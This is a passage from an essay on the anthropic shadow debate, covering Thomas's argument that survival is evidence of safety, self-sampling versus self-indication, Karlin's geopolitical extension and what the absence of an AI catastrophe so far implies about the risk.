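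Survivors on dangerous planets see too few eruptions. But survival is also evidence that a planet is safe, because people are alive on 91 of the safe planets and only 55 of the dangerous ones. Thomas argues that the two effects cancel. Correcting for the missing eruptions without counting survival as evidence is a form of base-rate neglect, like interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is.

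The same is true of longer records. If there are N periods, each with at most one catastrophe, then

probability of k catastrophes and survivors = C(N, k) × Pᵏ × (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ × (1 − Q)ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k periods have a catastrophe. The last factor doesn't contain P, so it can't favour one value of P over another. Ćirković and colleagues give this formula themselves, with different letters, so their own model supports Thomas here.

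A defender of the shadow might reply that people on Earth could never have observed their own extinction. Thomas answers with two characters, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jill would have lived to see an eruption that killed everyone on Earth, so she can treat the Earth's survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack can know everything about the Earth's history that Jill knows. The main difference is that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason to think this tells him anything about volcanoes.

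Thomas thinks our existence is evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, because we are more likely to be here if they are. The shadow seems plausible partly because it resembles fishing with a net that has six-inch holes, where catching only big fish isn't evidence of how many small ones are in the pond. Thomas points out that this depends on why the net has those holes. If someone designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that there are no small fish, and he thinks our existence is like this second net.

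Another reason to count survival as evidence is that ignoring it can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a company has two methods of training AI. One has a 50% chance of killing everyone each time it is used, the other is harmless, and nobody knows which is which. The company uses one method and everyone survives. If survival were no evidence, the company would have no reason to prefer the same method for its next model. But if it plans to use the same method twice, people survive both models in 125 of 200 worlds. If it plans to switch, they survive in only 100, because switching guarantees that it will use the dangerous method once.

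### Two ways of counting observers

Part of the dispute is about what people should infer from their own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of people who actually exist, called a reference class. Under the self-indication assumption, you also treat your existence as evidence that there are many people. The reason given in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* is that a universe with more people is more likely to contain any particular person.

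Jessica Taylor compares the two assumptions in a post subtitled *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. Suppose humanity will total either a billion people or a trillion, with equal probability, and you learn that you are among the first billion. Self-sampling then favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, because a random member of the larger population would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming so early. This reasoning is known as the doomsday argument. Self-indication initially favours the larger total by 1,000 to 1, so learning that you came early makes the two totals equally likely.

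Taylor then considers a world that has been through a cold war. The war's chance of causing extinction was either 99% or 10%, with each equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before the war, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Extinction removes every later observer, so Q = 1 and survivors never find an extinction in their past. Yet under both assumptions, a survivor should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, because humanity survives in 90% of low-risk worlds and 1% of high-risk worlds. The two assumptions give the same odds because the surviving worlds all have the same population.

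The commenters found a case where the assumptions give different answers. Suppose there are 100 inhabited planets, and either all are high-risk or all are low-risk. About one planet survives if they are high-risk, and about 90 survive if they are low-risk. The answer then depends on the reference class.

| Assumption | Reference class | Probability of high risk, given a clean record |
|---|---|---|
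| Self-indication | Makes little difference | 1.1% |
| Self-sampling | Everyone who ever lives | 2.0% |
| Self-sampling | Only people living after the cold war | 50% |

In the last row, everyone in the reference class has a clean record whether the risk was high or low, so the record isn't evidence for either. The anthropic shadow applies in full, but only if there are many planets with the same risk and the reference class leaves out everyone who lived before the danger passed. With a single planet, even this narrow class gives 1.1%.

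Few people defend such a narrow class, and Taylor calls it an odd choice. Lukas Finnveden used a two-planet example to work through a similar disagreement in the comments on Eli Rose's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), a forum post about Thomas's paper. He considers self-sampling unreasonable, especially with restrictive reference classes. Another commenter, trammell, agreed with him that Ćirković and colleagues hadn't argued for a restrictive class. Scott Alexander was more sympathetic, concluding that the shadow might be real if one accepts about as much weirdness as other puzzles about observers require.

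Thomas doesn't start from either assumption. In an earlier paper, *Doomsday and objective chance* (2021), he defends a version of the principle that people should usually match their beliefs to the known chances. If a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, you should normally be 50% confident of heads, even if the result will affect how many people exist. He expects that last claim to be controversial, but rejecting it would make ordinary reasoning about coins depend on how many people might live in the future.

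Alexander also pointed out that most planets can't support life. We shouldn't be surprised to live on one that can, and we can't infer that most planets are like ours. trammell replied that the Earth's long survival is poor evidence about other planets but good evidence about the Earth. A forecaster asking whether AI will kill people here needs only evidence about the Earth.

### Expecting a catastrophe because somebody survives

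In *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, Anatoly Karlin (2025) extends the argument into the future. He supposes that AGI is close, dangerous and hard to align. Futures where people survive contain far more observers than futures that soon end, and those observers may also remember or simulate the present. He infers that we probably live in a world that survives. Something may therefore have to stop AGI, so we should take seriously the possibility that a catastrophe short of extinction will happen before the early 2030s and delay it.

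Karlin's candidates include a war between the United States and China over Taiwan, and an AI-linked pandemic that turns the world against the technology. He guesses that a conventional war would delay AGI by perhaps five years and a nuclear war by several decades. He admits that the whole theory could be false, and that AGI could be far away or could align itself.

The argument seems to confuse being alive now with being alive later. Suppose war delays AGI in 10 of 100 worlds, and everyone in those worlds is still alive in 2040. By then, AGI has killed everyone in 60 of the other 90. War happens in 10 of the 40 worlds with survivors, or 25%. This is a correct forecast conditional on survival, and the break-even price of a contract on the war if extinction cancels all bets. But someone in Taipei deciding whether to move should use 10%, because all 100 worlds have people in them today.

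The sampling assumptions don't make Karlin's argument work. He relies on a version of self-sampling that applies to moments of experience instead of whole lives, but in Taylor's example self-sampling favours the future with fewer people. Self-indication favours the larger future only until you learn that you came early. Simulations could change this, because a surviving civilization that simulated our time would add observers who seem to be living in it. But there would have to be many such simulations, and the people in them would have to be conscious. Karlin says nobody yet understands consciousness well enough to judge whether they would be.

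A commenter called Ape in the coat compared the theory to believing that a psychic power protects civilization, with the power renamed to sound scientific. Another, avturchin, accepted Karlin's premises for the sake of argument but objected that a five-year delay would add too few observers to outweigh everyone who lived before the war. He thought the war would have to hold civilization at roughly its present level for about 1,000 years to add enough observers.

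### What "no AI catastrophe yet" is worth

If Thomas is right, our survival so far is evidence of safety, but its strength depends on how likely survival was under each rival view. Humans have existed for about 200,000 years. Thomas discusses a calculation in which surviving that long is roughly a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. He thinks the calculation needs no correction for the fact that we could only make it if we had survived.

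AI's record is much shorter. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance that AI kills everyone in a given year is equally likely to be 10% or 1%. The probability of surviving five years is 59% if the annual risk is 10%, and 95% if it is 1%. After five years without extinction, her confidence in the 10% figure should fall from 50% to 38%. After 50 years, it would fall below 1%.

But few pessimists think the risk is the same every year. Someone may believe that AI will kill everyone only when it can run an economy without human help. On that view, weaker systems never posed much danger of extinction, so a forecaster should have expected humanity to survive this long whether or not later systems will be dangerous. Our survival is then almost no evidence about those later systems, for reasons that have nothing to do with observers. It counts most against people who expected an early disaster. If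 someone had given a 40% chance that AI would have killed everyone by now, our survival would be real evidence against their model.

Accidents that people can survive are easier to interpret. If an accident has a 50% chance of happening, but only a 1% chance of killing everyone if it does, 49.7% of survivors will find it in their record, which is close to the true probability. A forecaster can therefore use a count of such accidents without taking a side on the anthropic shadow. A low count can also be reassuring. Taylor credits Michael Vassar with the point that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if such wars were common, we should expect to find evidence of one in our past. Similarly, someone who expects AI to cause many smaller disasters before a fatal one should become less worried if the smaller ones don't happen, though a pessimist who doesn't expect smaller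 disasters first would learn little from their absence.

Survivors can also see near misses, but they have to find out why each one ended safely. One of Taylor's commenters imagined investigating the close calls of the Cold War. An investigator might find that there were more safeguards than the public knew about, or that officers under extreme pressure often behave like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983. Either finding would suggest that the risk was lower than it looked. If a different stroke of luck had prevented war each time, the close calls would be more worrying.

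The selection effect mostly doesn't change how many near misses we count, but it does change which endings we can observe. Anyone who reads about a near miss that could have caused extinction will read that it ended safely. Suppose there have been ten. If each had a 50% chance of killing everyone, humanity would survive all ten in about one world in 1,000. If each had a 10% chance, it would survive in about 35 worlds in 100. On Thomas's argument, surviving all ten favours the lower risk by more than 350 to 1, whereas on the narrowest version of self-sampling it may favour neither. The 350 to 1 also assumes that the ten escapes were independent. If the same safeguard prevented all ten disasters, they mostly show that this safeguard works and are little evidence about an accident that bypasses it.
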